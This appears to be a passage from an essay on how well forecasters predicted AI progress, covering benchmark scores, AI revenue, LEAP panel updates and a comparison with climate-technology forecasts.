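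Confidence that AGI is near has risen from 33% to 44%. More evidence of the same kind would raise it further, but never above 50%, because fast benchmark progress doesn't help distinguish the first view from the third. Anyone who held the second view has a good reason to change their mind, and this probably includes many forecasters who gave low numbers for MATH and FrontierMath.

Revenue should be better at separating the first view from the third, since customers pay for AI they find useful. Patel has written that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported him, with revenue as a possible exception. Participants underestimated revenue, and their out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error. The more optimistic among them predicted that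 revenue would triple. From the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion, that would have meant $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

But the participants who underestimated revenue mostly had short timelines themselves. Epoch AI compared the two camps only on benchmarks, so nobody has shown that either camp did better on revenue. And $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of American GDP. Revenue could keep beating forecasts for years before AI can do most jobs, because companies can also earn more by finding more customers for tools that help people work.

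LEAP's panelists have raised their expectations slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity as an example of level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Their median dates for AGI were still more than 20 years away. Such small changes can be reasonable, because someone who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI has little reason to change their AGI date when AI reaches a benchmark earlier than expected.

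### One run of fast years

How good a forecast looks can depend on when someone checks it. In May 2025 Epoch AI's analyst expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The result was 40.7%, and he published an explanation of why he had expected too much. In September 2026 the score was 94%, and someone looking back then would probably say he had understood where the benchmark was heading, even though his forecast for 2025 was too bullish.

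The errors in these exercises haven't all been in the same direction. Forecasts of 2022 scores on MATH were far too low, AI Digest's participants were about right on benchmarks for 2025, and LEAP's early forecasts for 2026 were again far too low. People with short timelines can fairly say that few of the surprises have involved progress slower than forecast. But the surprises come from about five years of one technology, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than the number of benchmarks suggests.

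Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted progress in climate technology by 2024, and they expected far too much progress. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram and domain experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

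In both cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, as they had in AI, but this time their higher expectations made them less accurate. People who specialise in a technology may tend to expect more of it. That would make AI experts more accurate than superforecasters when AI moves quickly and less accurate when it moves slowly, even if they had no special insight into which would happen. The same could be true of people with short timelines, and only a slow period for AI would show whether they can predict one.

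AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. It closed on 25 January, before most of the year's events, and its questions cover all of 2026, so final results can't come out before January 2027. The most interesting comparison between camps will be on research speed, because people with short timelines expect AI to speed up its own development, and many people with long timelines doubt it.
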